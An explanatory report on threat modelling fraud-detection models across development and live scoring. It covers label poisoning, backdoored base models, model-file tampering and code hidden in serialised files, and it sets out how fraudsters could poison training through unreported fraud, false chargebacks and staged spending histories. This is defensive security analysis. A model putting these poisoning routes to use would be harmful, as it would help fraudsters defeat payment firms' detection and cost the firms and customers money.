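# Threat modelling the development environment and model files of machine-learning fraud detection systems

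## How a fraud detection model is built, stored and put into service

Fraud detection in payments means telling fraudulent transactions from legitimate ones, usually in a fraction of a second while a customer waits. Banks, card networks and online shops use both hand-written rules and machine learning to do this. A fraud detection model learns from past transactions, each labelled as fraudulent or legitimate, and gives a new transaction a score between 0 and 1. A high score usually leads to a block or a check by a human analyst.

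Threat modelling means listing what a system must protect, who might attack it, how, and with what effect, so that its owners can choose defences. For a fraud model, the list has to include the stages before live service, because an attacker can interfere when people collect the data, train the model on shared machines, save it to a file or copy that file to other computers.

In poisoning, the attacker changes what a model learns by inserting or altering training examples or labels. In model tampering, someone without authority changes the model's parameters, structure, preprocessing or threshold after training. Serialisation is the writing of a trained model to a file. In a serialisation attack, the attacker hides code in that file, and the code runs when a computer loads it, even if the model's scores stay the same. In evasion, the fraudster shapes a live transaction so that an unaltered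 model scores it as legitimate.

### An invented firm

A hypothetical payment firm retrains its model every month on 10 million labelled transactions, of which 10,000, or 0.1%, are fraud. Its scoring service, the live system that receives a transaction and returns a score, blocks any payment that scores 0.9 or more. All these numbers are invented, but the fraud rate is of a realistic order of magnitude. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a European retail bank's card model that handles about 4.2 million payments a day, roughly 0.08% of them fraudulent.

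| Step | What the firm stores | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment records | Amount, time, merchant, device | Customers, merchants and fraudsters, by making payments |
| Features | Columns computed from the records | Data engineers and their scheduled jobs; outside data suppliers |
| Fraud labels | Fraudulent or legitimate, per past payment | Customers and card issuers through disputes; analysts |
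| Training | Code, notebooks, settings, passwords for other systems | Data scientists; anyone who can change the code repository |
| Artifact storage | Model files from every training run | Training jobs; storage administrators |
| Model registry | Approved versions and their records | Release staff and release software |
| Scoring service | The loaded model, the threshold, lookup tables | Deployment software; operators |
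| Decisions | Scores, actions, rules, case notes | The scoring service; analysts |

### Records, features and labels

Engineers turn raw records into features, the columns on which a model trains. The bank's model in *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* has 87 features, which cover the payment, its distance from the cardholder's home region, the device and login method, and the number and total value of the card's payments over the past hour, day and week. A fraudster chooses many of the underlying values just by making payments.

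Other columns come from outside the firm. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud on Brazil's instant-payment system, trains its scorer partly on a shared directory, with fields for the receiving account's age, past settlements and fraud markers. In the simulation, the number of settlements over 12 months alone reached an AUC of 0.986. (AUC is the chance that a random fraud ranks as riskier than a random legitimate payment.) Real fraud may well be harder to separate from legitimate payments, but if a scorer relies this heavily on one field, anyone who can write to that field can influence its scores.

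A fraud label records whether a past transaction was fraudulent or legitimate. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the travel site Booking.com, describes two sources of labels. A firm's own investigators take minutes to days over a case, while outside notices, such as a card issuer's report, take days to weeks. Many outside notices begin with a chargeback, a customer's demand that the bank reverse a card payment, so the label depends partly on the customer noticing the fraud and reporting it truthfully. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) notes that some customers rarely check their statements, which leaves frauds labelled as legitimate payments in the data.

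Fraud labels can take months to arrive. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TRIDENT-Seq*, measured the delay at the payments company Ant International for transactions from April and May 2026. Of the fraud labels, 65.5% had arrived after 30 days, 93.9% after 90 days and 99% after 135 days. They counted only labels that had arrived by late October, so the true delays are somewhat longer. If the invented firm's labels arrived at that pace and it trained on payments 30 days old, about 3,450 of its 10,000 frauds would still be labelled legitimate in the data.

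*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls the gap between a decision and its label the "blind period". During this period the firm cannot directly measure whether its model has got worse, whatever the cause.

Blocked payments are harder to label, since a payment that never went through cannot produce a chargeback. In *SR-Fraud*, a study of data from a production payment stream by researchers at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026) point out that missed fraud eventually shows up, while a wrongly blocked customer leaves no record of having been honest. Tax and colleagues describe one remedy, a control group made up of a share of payments that the firm always approves. This gives unbiased labels but costs the firm whatever fraud it lets through.

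Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proposes random audits instead, in which analysts also check a random sample of the payments that the system would otherwise have handled alone. Audits take up analysts' time immediately but become useful only when the labels mature. Deng also proves that old labels, however many a firm holds, cannot bound the error rate of today's automatic decisions unless the firm assumes something about how fast that rate can change.

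### How gradient-boosted trees produce a score

Production systems typically combine rules with gradient-boosted trees, according to Tan and colleagues. A decision tree is a short chain of yes-or-no questions about the features, such as whether the amount is above 400 or whether the card has been used with this device before. Each chain ends in a leaf that holds a number. Boosting adds trees one at a time and fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. *An extreme Gradient Boosting (XGBoost) Trees approach* (2025) describes the model's output as the sum of the numbers from all the trees.

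For fraud the sum is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of fraud divided by the probability of no fraud:

z = b + f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_K(x)

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the transaction, f₁ to f_K are the leaf numbers it reaches in the K trees, and b is a starting value, normally the log-odds of fraud in the training data. At the invented firm, b is ln(0.001/0.999), or about −6.9. A score of 0.9 corresponds to ln(0.9/0.1), or about +2.2, so the trees must add roughly 9.1 before the firm automatically blocks a payment. If they add 9.4, the score is 0.92 and the payment is blocked. If the total were 0.5 lower, the score would be 0.88 and the payment would not be automatically blocked. Someone who could edit the stored model could cause this by lowering b by 0.5.

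The labels set the leaf numbers. In common versions of the method a leaf's value is

η × Σ(y − p) / (Σp(1 − p) + λ)

where the sums run over the training payments in that leaf, y is 1 for fraud and 0 for a legitimate payment, p is the current score, η is a learning rate that shrinks each tree's contribution, and λ is a penalty that restrains extreme values. The scorer in *PixSim* has 200 trees of up to 31 leaves, at least 50 payments in each leaf, a learning rate of 0.08 and a penalty of 1.

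With those settings and the invented firm's data, the first tree might have a leaf with 50 payments, five of them fraud. The errors would sum to 5 − 50 × 0.001, or 4.95, the denominator would be about 1.05, and the leaf would add about 0.38 to the log-odds. If someone relabelled the five frauds as legitimate, changing only five of the 10 million labels, and the tree still made the same split, the leaf's value would fall to just below zero.

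Because fraud is so rare, some teams give each fraud example extra weight in training. Han and colleagues do this for TRIDENT-Seq, a neural network, by setting each example's weight to the total number of examples divided by twice the number in its class. At the invented firm, this rule would give each fraud a weight of 500 and each legitimate payment about 0.5. One fraud label would then count for as much as 999 legitimate ones, which helps the model detect fraud but also makes a wrong label more harmful. Weighting also inflates the scores, so the firm would have to recalibrate them before a score of 0.9 again meant a 90% chance of fraud.

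### Testing a model when fraud is rare

Before release, the firm tests the model on transactions later than those it trained on. Accuracy is a nearly useless measure for this test because fraud is so rare. If 10,000 of 10 million payments were fraudulent, a model that scored every payment at zero would be right 99.9% of the time and catch no fraud. An attack that made the firm miss 1,000 more frauds would lower accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

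Teams instead measure recall within a budget, which is the share of all fraud that falls among the payments they can act on. Han and colleagues set the budget at 0.5% of traffic. At the invented firm's volume, that is 50,000 payments, or five for every fraudulent one.

Even the better measures are noisy when there are few frauds. One of Ant's businesses had 732 fraud examples for training. Average precision summarises how well a model ranks the riskiest payments, and over three training runs with all of those labels, its standard deviation was about half its mean. That much ordinary variation would make a small deliberate change to the data hard to detect.

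### What the model file contains and where it goes

The trees cannot score a raw payment by themselves. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026), which covers changing data in general rather than fraud, describes a typical set of supporting components: an encoder that turns categories into columns of numbers, an imputer that fills gaps with the median, and a recalibration step that maps raw scores to observed frequencies. Its setup combines the data transformations in a single pipeline.

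A saved fraud model can hold all of these. It may also hold the decision threshold, custom code for the firm's own features, and scalers, which put numbers on a common range and matter more for neural networks than for trees. The threshold can also be stored in the settings of the decision system, under different permissions. Each part affects the outcome. For example, if someone changed the encoder so that it assigned a risky type of merchant to a low-risk column, the scores would shift even though the trees were unchanged. Python teams often save these parts together with pickle, the language's built-in format, whose files can call functions when loaded.

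*Becoming the trainer*, Hawkins's report from IBM's security-testing team on attacks against training systems, describes how model files are created and stored. Data scientists run experiments from notebooks, documents that combine code with its results, and the training code runs on rented cloud machines. Each run writes its model files, parameters and metadata to artifact storage. The model registry tracks the versions that the firm can deploy, typically the best performers. Automation commonly pulls new code from the repository and runs it, so someone who can write to the repository may be able to control a training machine. If the registry only points to a file in artifact storage, a person who can overwrite that file may be able to change the registered model without any rights in the registry.

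When the scoring service starts or receives a new version, it deserialises the model file (reads it back into memory). Any code hidden in the file could run at that moment, before the first payment arrives.

### Live decisions and the next retraining

*Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Ant International scores live payments. A feature platform gathers the payment's details and the histories of the user, card and device. A model service computes the score, and a strategy platform combines it with the active rules and returns a decision. The whole process must finish within 250 milliseconds, which leaves little time for security checks on each request. Ant computes its numerical summaries of the links between users offline, before the payment is made, and the feature platform only looks them up. An attacker who could change these stored summaries could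 influence scores without altering the model or the payment.

Deng describes how firms often use two thresholds, approving payments that score below the lower one, blocking those above the upper one and sending the rest to analysts. The invented firm's upper threshold is 0.9. Its analysts review payments that score in a band below that, and their decisions become labels. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) keeps this feedback separate from older labels. It trains one classifier on recent alerts that investigators have checked and another on transactions old enough to count as settled, then combines the two scores.

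Fraud detection models become less accurate as fraudsters change their methods. In a nine-week replay of payments, Tan and colleagues found that precision (the share of blocked payments that are fraud) and recall were both about four percentage points higher for a periodically retrained tree model than for a fixed one. During a burst of 206 linked frauds, the retrained model's recall was nine points higher, although both models missed much of the burst. Tax and colleagues say that e-commerce companies have the computing power to retrain every day.

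Frequent retraining increases security risk because each cycle takes in new labels from customers, runs the training code again and puts a new model file into service. The old model's decisions also determine which payments can be labelled, so a fraud that it wrongly approves and nobody reports goes back into the training data as a legitimate payment.

### Models that start from someone else's training

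Several large payment companies have begun to pretrain general models on transaction histories and then adapt them to particular tasks. Ant's is the best-documented one in live use. Without using any fraud labels, Han and colleagues train one encoder, a network of 93 million parameters that turns a payment history into numbers. Each business then trains its own copy further on its own labels. The company began using the model for small merchants in June 2026, and in a randomised trial across its payment businesses the loss rate was 37.9% lower than with periodically refitted boosted trees. Han and colleagues report the same trial in the paper on Antom 3-in-1, under that model's name, so the two papers should be counted as one piece of evidence from the company itself.

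Elsewhere the picture is more mixed:

- *TREASURE* (2025), on Visa's model, gives offline results and describes full deployment as work in progress.
- *TransactionGPT* (2025) reports a 22% relative gain over a production model at detecting anomalies, on data from one of the world's largest payment networks.
- *CADENCE* (2026) summarises PRAGMA, a model from the banking app Revolut, which trained on 24 billion events from 26 million users and counts fraud detection among its uses.
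- Mastercard is training a model on billions of anonymised transactions.
- Stripe claims that its payments model raised detection of card-testing attacks (bulk trials of stolen card numbers) on large businesses by 64%.
- Plaid, which connects apps to bank accounts, has said that its fraud and payment-risk models "remain purpose-built for their domains". In May 2026 its chief executive nevertheless announced foundation models for fraud and other uses, as Perret (2026), in *Everything we announced at Plaid Effects 2026*, recounts.

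Boosted trees are still the usual choice, and the pretrained models in live use belong mostly to companies large enough to train them on their own records. Smaller firms may follow in one of two ways. They could build a model on their own data and feed its output into their existing systems, for which NVIDIA's *Why Financial Institutions Are Converging on Transaction Foundation Models*, a vendor's article, offers a ready-made example. They could also obtain a base model from outside and train it further on their own data, as in the fraud scenario in Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, written for the UK government.

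Starting from a base model reduces the number of labelled examples the fraud team needs, which helps because labels are scarce. It also brings in a file whose training data the team never saw, with far more parameters than anyone could read through. By comparison, the PixSim scorer has at most 6,200 leaf values across its 200 trees. Even within one company, the fraud team may be using a colleague's encoder without checking it, and a fault in a shared encoder can spread to every business that starts from a copy of it.

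## Drawing a threat model that covers development as well as live scoring

In 2025 the UK government published a guide by Sotiropoulos to implementing its voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI. The guide works through each provision of the code for four example systems, including a fraud detector. In the fraud detection example, a mid-size software company selects an open-access classifier (a model that anyone can download), trains it on additional datasets and hosts the result as a service. The service uses only transaction data and does not judge customers' personal characteristics, which keeps the scenario outside the European Union's ban on social scoring.

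In a one-sentence entry under Provision 3.1, which covers threat modelling, Sotiropoulos tells the fraud company to include "both the inference system and the development environment". The inference system is the live scoring service. The development environment consists of the data stores, notebooks, training jobs, tracking servers and registries that people use to make the model.

The threat model should include the development environment because poisoning, model tampering and serialisation attacks happen there. Threats to the scoring service include evasion and three attacks on secrecy. In extraction, an attacker copies a model by querying it many times. In inversion and inference, an attacker studies the model's outputs to learn about the training data, such as whether a particular person's records were in it. The company should document how likely each threat is, how severe its effects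 would be and what would reduce it.

### Related entries in the UK guide

Provision 3.1.1 calls for new threat modelling whenever a setting changes. For the invented fraud company, Sotiropoulos mentions changes to the features, the detection threshold and the tables that rate locations by risk, but his only example of a resulting threat, evasion, is too narrow. An employee working with fraudsters might propose raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.95 so that the company would no longer automatically block a payment that scored 0.92. A new location table is also a data file, so the company needs to know who supplied it and who can edit it.

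Sotiropoulos also advises the company to require a threat model before it approves a deployment. The invented firm releases a model every month, so rewriting the whole threat model each time would soon become a formality. The firm could instead check whether the data flow, suppliers or permissions have changed since the last release, and redo the analysis only where they have.

Under provision 3.1.3, the company ranks its risks by impact and likelihood. Sotiropoulos rates poisoning, backdoors and evasion as High because they could lead to costly fraudulent transactions. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input carries a pattern the attacker chose, called the trigger. The entry gives no figures for how often these attacks happen, and it omits serialisation attacks, which his entry for 3.1 includes. A firm that copied the three ratings would have no rating for code hidden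 in a model file, which could give an attacker control of the machine that makes every decision.

Provision 3.2 concerns threats that developers cannot remove. Sotiropoulos's example is again evasion, where the developers tell the operators about the threat and the operators monitor live inputs for suspicious patterns. Similarly, if the developers cannot verify training labels from a certain source, they should tell the operators which source it is.

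### The invented firm's data flow

A threat model usually starts with a diagram of how data and code move. To bring the invented firm closer to the guide's scenario, suppose it also downloads a base model, trains it further on its own payments, and feeds that model's output to its boosted trees as an extra feature.

The firm records each payment along with the scoring service's decision, and adds fraud labels over the following weeks. Once a month, a training job reads the records and labels, installs software packages, loads the base model and runs code from the repository. It writes a model file to artifact storage. After staff approve the new version in the registry, release software copies the file to the scoring service.

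A trust boundary is a point where data or code passes from a less trusted party or system to a more trusted one. The firm has six:

- **Payments** enter the records from anyone with a card or an account.
- **Labels** come from customers, issuers and analysts, weeks later and by a different route. Checks on the payment therefore do nothing to verify its label.
- **Outside components** (packages, the base model and suppliers' data) enter the training environment.
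- **Code** passes from data scientists' notebooks and the repository into training jobs, which hold production data and passwords.
- **Model files** pass from artifact storage, where experimental runs also write, to the scoring service.
- **Settings**, such as the threshold and lookup tables, pass from operators to the live decision system.

A threat model that covers only the scoring service treats the trained model as given. It would include the boundary for payments and perhaps the one for settings. The label boundary is easy to miss even in a wider threat model, because labels come from business departments, such as customer service and disputes, that may not think of themselves as part of the machine-learning system.

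### Four attackers

Researchers commonly describe an attacker by goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that these descriptions focus too much on the model, which is only one component of a larger system. For the invented firm, the most useful way to distinguish attackers is by what each can reach.

A fraudster who can only transact opens accounts, makes payments and sees whether they go through, but does not see the score or the features. He can still write to two of the firm's data stores without breaking in, because his payments enter the records and his disputes, or his failure to dispute, affect the labels.

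A harmful file may come from a supplier of packages, base models or data feeds, either because the supplier is dishonest or because an attacker broke into its systems earlier. In both cases, the firm fetches the file itself. Many firms are exposed to this kind of attack. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Of these, 48.1% took third-party models and trained them further, and 88.8% used open-source code.

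Insiders already have legitimate access, and the damage they can do depends on their role. An analyst can close fraud cases as legitimate, a data scientist can change the training code, and an operator can edit the threshold or mark a merchant as low-risk. Insiders also know which changes their colleagues would notice.

An intruder with stolen credentials has the same access as their owner but usually knows less about the firm's systems. The intruder may want customer records or a ransom and have no interest in fraud scores. The first account matters less than the other systems it can lead to. For example, a data scientist's login may open a notebook that contains the password to artifact storage.

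These attackers can also work together. A fraudster who cannot reach the threshold could pay an operator who can.

### Applying STRIDE

STRIDE is a Microsoft method that sorts threats into six categories, whose initials form its name. Each category is the failure of one security property.

| Category | Property that fails | Example at the invented firm |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | An intruder logs in as a member of the release staff |
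| Tampering | Integrity | Someone overwrites a model file in artifact storage |
| Repudiation | Proof of who did what | An analyst closes fraud cases through a shared account and later denies it |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | A notebook left open to the network exposes payment histories |
| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of requests delays scores until payments time out |
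| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Code in a package gains a training job's access to production data |

The firm's security team would check every trust boundary for all six STRIDE threats. At the label boundary, for example, someone might forge a card issuer's notice (spoofing), edit the label store (tampering) or delete the record of who changed a case (repudiation).

STRIDE works less well when the attacker uses the system as any customer might. Suppose a group of fraudsters makes payments between accounts it controls, in a pattern it plans to use later with stolen cards. Nobody disputes the payments, so the firm labels them legitimate. The group has not forged an identity, edited a stored record or exceeded its permissions, but the training data now contains examples chosen to mislead the model. An experienced analyst might class this as tampering, but someone who looks only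 for unauthorised changes would miss it.

Catalogues of attacks on AI help fill this gap. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a collection of attackers' tactics and techniques. It draws on observed attacks, academic research and demonstrations by red teams, which attack systems with the owner's permission. The OWASP AI Exchange, from a non-profit group known for its work on web security, lists threats to AI and controls against them. Sotiropoulos recommends that the fraud company use the Exchange as its reference during design and both catalogues to train staff. In his chatbot example, he suggests a threat modelling template that combines STRIDE with AI threats from either catalogue.

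After checking each boundary with STRIDE, the team can go through a catalogue of attack techniques and mark where each one could enter. MITRE and OWASP keep revising their lists, so the team should write down which release it used and compare it with the current one at every review. Otherwise the threat model might never include techniques added after the first workshop.

### The threat table

The table lists twelve threats that cover the main routes into the invented firm. The fifth column gives the control the firm should put in place first, and the last column shows whether an endpoint-only threat model would include the threat.

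| Threat | Entry point | Access needed | Effect | First control | Endpoint-only? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Live payment | A card or account | Fraud scores below 0.9 | Monitoring of live inputs | Yes |
| Extraction | Repeated payments | Many cards or accounts | Attacker builds a copy for practising evasion | Limits on repeated attempts | Yes |
| Inversion and inference | Scores shown to merchants | A merchant login | Attacker learns about people in the training data | Show decisions without scores | Yes |
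| Denial of service | Scoring service's network address | None | Scores arrive too late | Limits on traffic | Yes |
| Label poisoning | Disputes, reports, case decisions | Accounts, or an analyst's login | Next model learns some fraud as legitimate | Checks on labels by source | No |
| Poisoned data feed | Supplier's delivery | Write access at the supplier | Model learns from false values | Comparison with earlier deliveries | No |
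| Backdoored base model | Model download | Control of the publisher's account | Fraud with the trigger scores low | List of approved sources | No |
| Malicious package | Package installation | Control of a package | Code runs with the training job's rights | Fixed versions from an internal store | No |
| Altered training code | Code repository | Permission to change code | Attacker can change data, labels or model | Review by a second person | No |
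| Model tampering | Artifact storage | Permission to overwrite files | Chosen payments score low | Signature check before loading | No |
| Code in a model file | Loading of the file | Ability to supply or replace the file | Attacker controls the loading machine | File format that cannot run code | Partly |
| Changed threshold or lookup table | Decision settings | An operator's login | Fraud passes an unaltered model | Approval by a second person | Partly |

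An endpoint-only threat model would miss six of the twelve rows and cover two others only in part. Code in a model file may run on the scoring machine, which the threat model includes, but it arrives through storage, which the threat model leaves out. The same code could also run earlier, when a data scientist loads the file in a notebook. The threat model would include changed settings only if it listed operators as possible attackers.

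Testing the scoring service harder would not make up for the missing rows. A tester could send the service thousands of malformed and disguised payments, and it might handle them all correctly even though someone had lowered the model's starting value, b, so that some fraud scored just under 0.9.

The table also shows how often one control covers several attackers. Having a second person review code changes helps against both a dishonest data scientist and an intruder using the data scientist's login. It does nothing about a customer's false report, so the firm also needs to check the labels, however secure its computers are.

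### What other methods add

Mauri and Damiani's *STRIDE-AI* adapts STRIDE to machine learning by starting from assets, the things that people create or use at each stage of a model's life. It sorts these into data, models, actors, processes, tools and artefacts. For each asset, a team using the method records its purpose, what it depends on and how it could fail, listing the failures through failure mode and effects analysis. The team then matches each failure to a STRIDE category.

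At the invented firm, the label store is meant to record which past payments were fraudulent. It depends on customers noticing fraud, issuers reporting it and analysts judging cases correctly. It fails when it records a fraud as "legitimate", which can happen because a notice is late, a cardholder never read the statement or somebody lied. The effect on training is the same in all three cases. A method that starts from failures therefore covers honest errors and attacks in one analysis, which suits fraud data because the two are hard to tell apart.

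STRIDE-AI also redefines the security properties. In ordinary security, a system is available if people can use it when they need it. STRIDE-AI adds that a model's outputs must serve its intended purpose, so a poisoned model that answers every request on time can still fail on availability. Under its stricter test for confidentiality, a training set is confidential if someone who observes the model learns no more about any record than they would from a model trained with a random record in its place.

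The published example is a solar energy company that uses a model to predict equipment failures. Data loggers at the power stations sign their readings, so an attacker cannot easily insert false ones. The labels are added later on the company's platform, and the signatures do not protect them. An attacker with access to the platform could reverse the labels on genuine readings. A payment firm has the same weakness if it authenticates each transaction but accepts its fraud label from another system without checking it.

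The example ranks threats with DREAD, which scores each one from 1 to 10 on damage, reproducibility, ease of exploitation, number of people affected and ease of discovery. These scores depend heavily on who assigns them, and security specialists now use DREAD mainly for quick first estimates.

Sotiropoulos mentions PASTA as an alternative to STRIDE. It has seven stages and puts more weight on business risk. It would suit a firm that wants to tie each threat to expected fraud losses, though it takes more work. For a mid-size company, plain STRIDE with one AI catalogue is probably the best start. STRIDE-AI's asset-by-asset analysis is most useful for labels, features and the base model, where ordinary STRIDE is weakest.

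### Whether real fraudsters would attack training

Many security practitioners doubt that elaborate attacks on machine learning deserve much attention. Fraudsters want money, and they have no reason to interfere with the model's training if disguising a payment works.

Apruzzese and colleagues make the best-known case for this view. Thousands of research papers describe attacks that use gradients, which show how a small change to an input would alter a model's output, or similarly advanced methods. But in the few recorded failures outside laboratories, the attackers mostly guessed. Apruzzese and colleagues' explanation is that attackers choose the cheapest method that works, and defenders spend first on the attacks they see most. They quote the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who asked why he should prioritise disguised inputs when so many other, more common attacks already got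 past detection.

In the slides for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) report that they searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. They found no incident caused by adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model err. They also studied a security company's detector for phishing websites. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 phishing pages. Most of these looked unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the attackers had used tricks that security staff have known for decades.

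In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* also describes Facebook's spam defences, which combine machine learning and other techniques in several layers. The outer layers stop attacks that depend on large numbers of attempts, and an attacker must get past every layer to succeed.

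*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about systems that detect network intrusions. Outsiders cannot see such a model's gradients or easily query it, so simple changes made blindly are the more practical attack. With payments, anyone with a card can test the system by trying to pay, though a declined payment may lead the bank to block the card.

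Other research casts doubt on the evidence that such attacks happen at all. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examines supposedly real-world attacks, most of them from the ATLAS case studies. In some, academics attacked a live system without malice. In others, the attack would not have achieved what a real criminal wanted. The invented firm can therefore use ATLAS to learn which attacks are possible, but it should not use the number of case studies to estimate how often they occur.

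Forecasts have also been unreliable. In 2020, the research company Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would use poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial examples. At the end of 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues could cite only a few recorded failures of any kind.

### What the evidence leaves open

This evidence is much stronger for elaborate evasion than for other attacks. The case studies by Apruzzese and colleagues cover only evasion, and phishing and spam detectors may attract different attackers from payment systems. Even on gradients, the researchers' slides end with the admission "We cannot prove it (yet)". The absence of incidents in a public database is also weaker evidence about attacks on training, because a bank has little reason to publish such an incident and may not recognise it. A poisoned model looks much like one that has become outdated.

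Apruzzese and colleagues' economic argument also supports a wider threat model. If attackers take the easiest route, some will ignore the model and attack the systems around it. Someone with an operator's password can raise the threshold without knowing any machine learning, and someone who plants code in a package does not need to know what the training job is for. Apruzzese and colleagues note that red teams testing machine-learning systems often succeed through security gaps unrelated to the model, so they ask researchers to model the whole system.

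Survey data gives a rough idea of how many organisations are exposed. Grosse and colleagues asked their 271 participants what people outside the company could reach:

| Condition | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Outsiders could not access the training data | 71.6% |
| The training data was public | 6.6% |
| Outsiders had the access needed for evasion without seeing the model | 34.6% |
| Outsiders had the access needed for evasion with the model in hand | 4.1% |
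| Outsiders could both change training data and submit live inputs, as a backdoor requires | 4.7% |

On these figures, outsiders can attempt evasion about five times as often as they can directly access training data, which supports the sceptics. However, nearly half the participants trained third-party models further, and a supplier who had already put a backdoor into such a model would not need access to their data. The survey also counts only the access participants knew about. A payment firm might well answer that its training data is closed, although its customers add to that data every day.

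Only 4.8% of the participants, or about 13 people, worked in finance and insurance. The survey ran from April to July 2023 and measured access rather than attacks. Grosse and colleagues mention that their earlier research found cases of poisoning outside the laboratory. Neither study gives an attack rate for fraud models.

Poisoning was practitioners' main worry in a 2020 survey of 28 companies summarised by Apruzzese and colleagues, although most participants did not know how to answer questions about attacks on machine learning. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) also reports that practitioners worry most about poisoning and model theft, while most research concerns evasion. It cites interviews in which 24% of practitioners had not heard of any of four common types of attack. These answers show what people fear, and people who have never heard of an attack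 are unlikely to report one.

### How much data an attacker would have to change

Researchers who study poisoning often give the attacker unrealistic power. Grosse and colleagues looked at a review of 16 poisoning papers, mostly about images, and found that 13 assumed an attacker could alter between 10% and 30% of the training data. At the invented firm, 10% would be a million payments, more than any fraudster could plausibly control.

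For fraud data, the share of fraud examples an attacker can change is a better measure than the share of all data, because frauds are far fewer than legitimate payments. In a training set of 10 million payments that includes 10,000 frauds, an attacker who got 1,000 frauds labelled "legitimate" would change 0.01% of the data but 10% of the fraud examples. If those 1,000 payments also shared a feature, such as merchant type, they might be most of the training examples of that kind of fraud. An outsider can reach only a small share of the data, which gives some protection, but less than the overall percentage suggests.

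### When an attack on development pays

The economic argument can be put as a rough formula. An attack on development is worth its cost when

n × v × d × t > C

where n is the number of fraudulent payments the group attempts each month, v is their average value, d is the fall in the share that the firm blocks, t is how many months the attack lasts, and C is what it costs. The formula leaves out the risk of arrest, which matters most to insiders.

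Suppose, using invented figures, that an operator's stolen login and the work of using it cost £30,000, and that the attack lowers the share of fraudulent payments blocked from 70% to 20% for one month. A fraudster who attempts 20 payments of £200 would gain only £2,000 from the attack and would do better to stick to evasion. A group that attempts 1,000 would gain £100,000, more than three times its costs. Most fraudsters can therefore prefer cheaper evasion, but a few large groups have good reason to attack the development environment.

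How long an attack lasts also matters. At the invented firm, an altered model file stays in use until the next monthly release, unless the attacker can alter that one too. Poisoned labels take longer to have an effect because they must first reach the training data, but they can then influence every model trained on them until the firm corrects or removes them.

### Ranking the firm's threats

The firm should rate evasion High because it happens constantly and needs no special access. It should also rate stolen credentials, malicious packages and code in model files High, because these attacks need ordinary hacking skills and one success could expose several systems at once.

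Label poisoning is harder to rate. A fraudster needs only accounts and patience to attempt it, but he cannot see whether it worked until the firm retrains the model, and there is little public evidence of how often anyone tries. Sotiropoulos rates it High, and the possible losses are large enough to justify that. The firm should still record that its estimate of the likelihood is a guess, and revise the rating if its own checks find groups of accounts with suspicious disputes.

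A backdoor in the base model is probably the least likely of the serious threats, since the attacker would have to tamper with a model that the firm happened to choose and then commit fraud against that firm. It is also the easiest to eliminate. Sotiropoulos recommends a simpler model, such as gradient-boosted trees, where a company must be able to explain its decisions. If the invented firm's trees performed almost as well without the downloaded model, the firm could eliminate the threat by dropping that model.

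## Poisoning through transactions and fraud labels

Even if the hypothetical firm stopped using the downloaded model, its own customers could still poison the next model, which is trained on their payments and disputes. A fraudster with a few accounts controls the amount, recipient and timing of his payments, and can often influence whether anyone disputes them.

Attackers already try to poison other live classifiers. Bursztein's *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) reviews attacks on systems such as spam filters and antivirus software. The most common kind of poisoning he reports seeing is model skewing, in which attackers try to pollute the training data. He gives no figures for payment fraud.

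### How an outsider's payments become training data

One route is the false history of normal spending mentioned earlier, which a group builds by making harmless payments between its own accounts in the pattern it plans to use for fraud. The payments take effect immediately because many features summarise an account's past, such as how often it has paid the same recipient. They also affect the model after retraining, because the trees have then learned from hundreds of harmless examples of the pattern.

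The group can also commit fraud that nobody reports. If it opened the paying accounts under invented names, there is no real customer to complain. If it uses stolen cards, it can keep the amounts small enough for cardholders to overlook. Late reports also help the group, because the firm trains on payments 30 days old, so a complaint made after six weeks arrives too late for that month's model.

False chargebacks have the opposite effect. A customer disputes a genuine payment, the firm labels it fraudulent, and the next model gives similar payments higher fraud scores. Suppose a small merchant takes 1,000 payments a month, one of them fraudulent. If 100 customers falsely disputed their payments, the merchant's apparent fraud rate would rise from 0.1% to 10.1%, and the next model would probably send more of the merchant's genuine payments to analysts. A competitor might want that, and so might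 a fraudster if complaints about blocked payments led the firm to raise its threshold.

An outsider can also mislead the analysts who review borderline payments. A fraudster who answers the firm's call and tells a convincing story may get the payment marked legitimate. The firm is likely to trust that label more than one based only on the absence of a complaint.

### Harming the whole model or protecting chosen payments

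*SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, distinguishes untargeted attacks, which make a model worse overall, from targeted attacks, which make it misjudge particular cases. Most fraudsters would prefer a targeted attack, because a model that fails on only one kind of payment can stay in use for months, while widespread failure soon attracts attention. An untargeted attack would suit someone who wanted to disrupt the firm or extort money from it.

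The same paper separates label flipping from clean-label attacks, in which the attacker changes the features but leaves the label correct. An unreported fraud has the same effect as a flipped label, and an analyst who investigated it could correct the label. A false history resembles a clean-label attack because its payments are legitimate, so checking their labels would not remove them.

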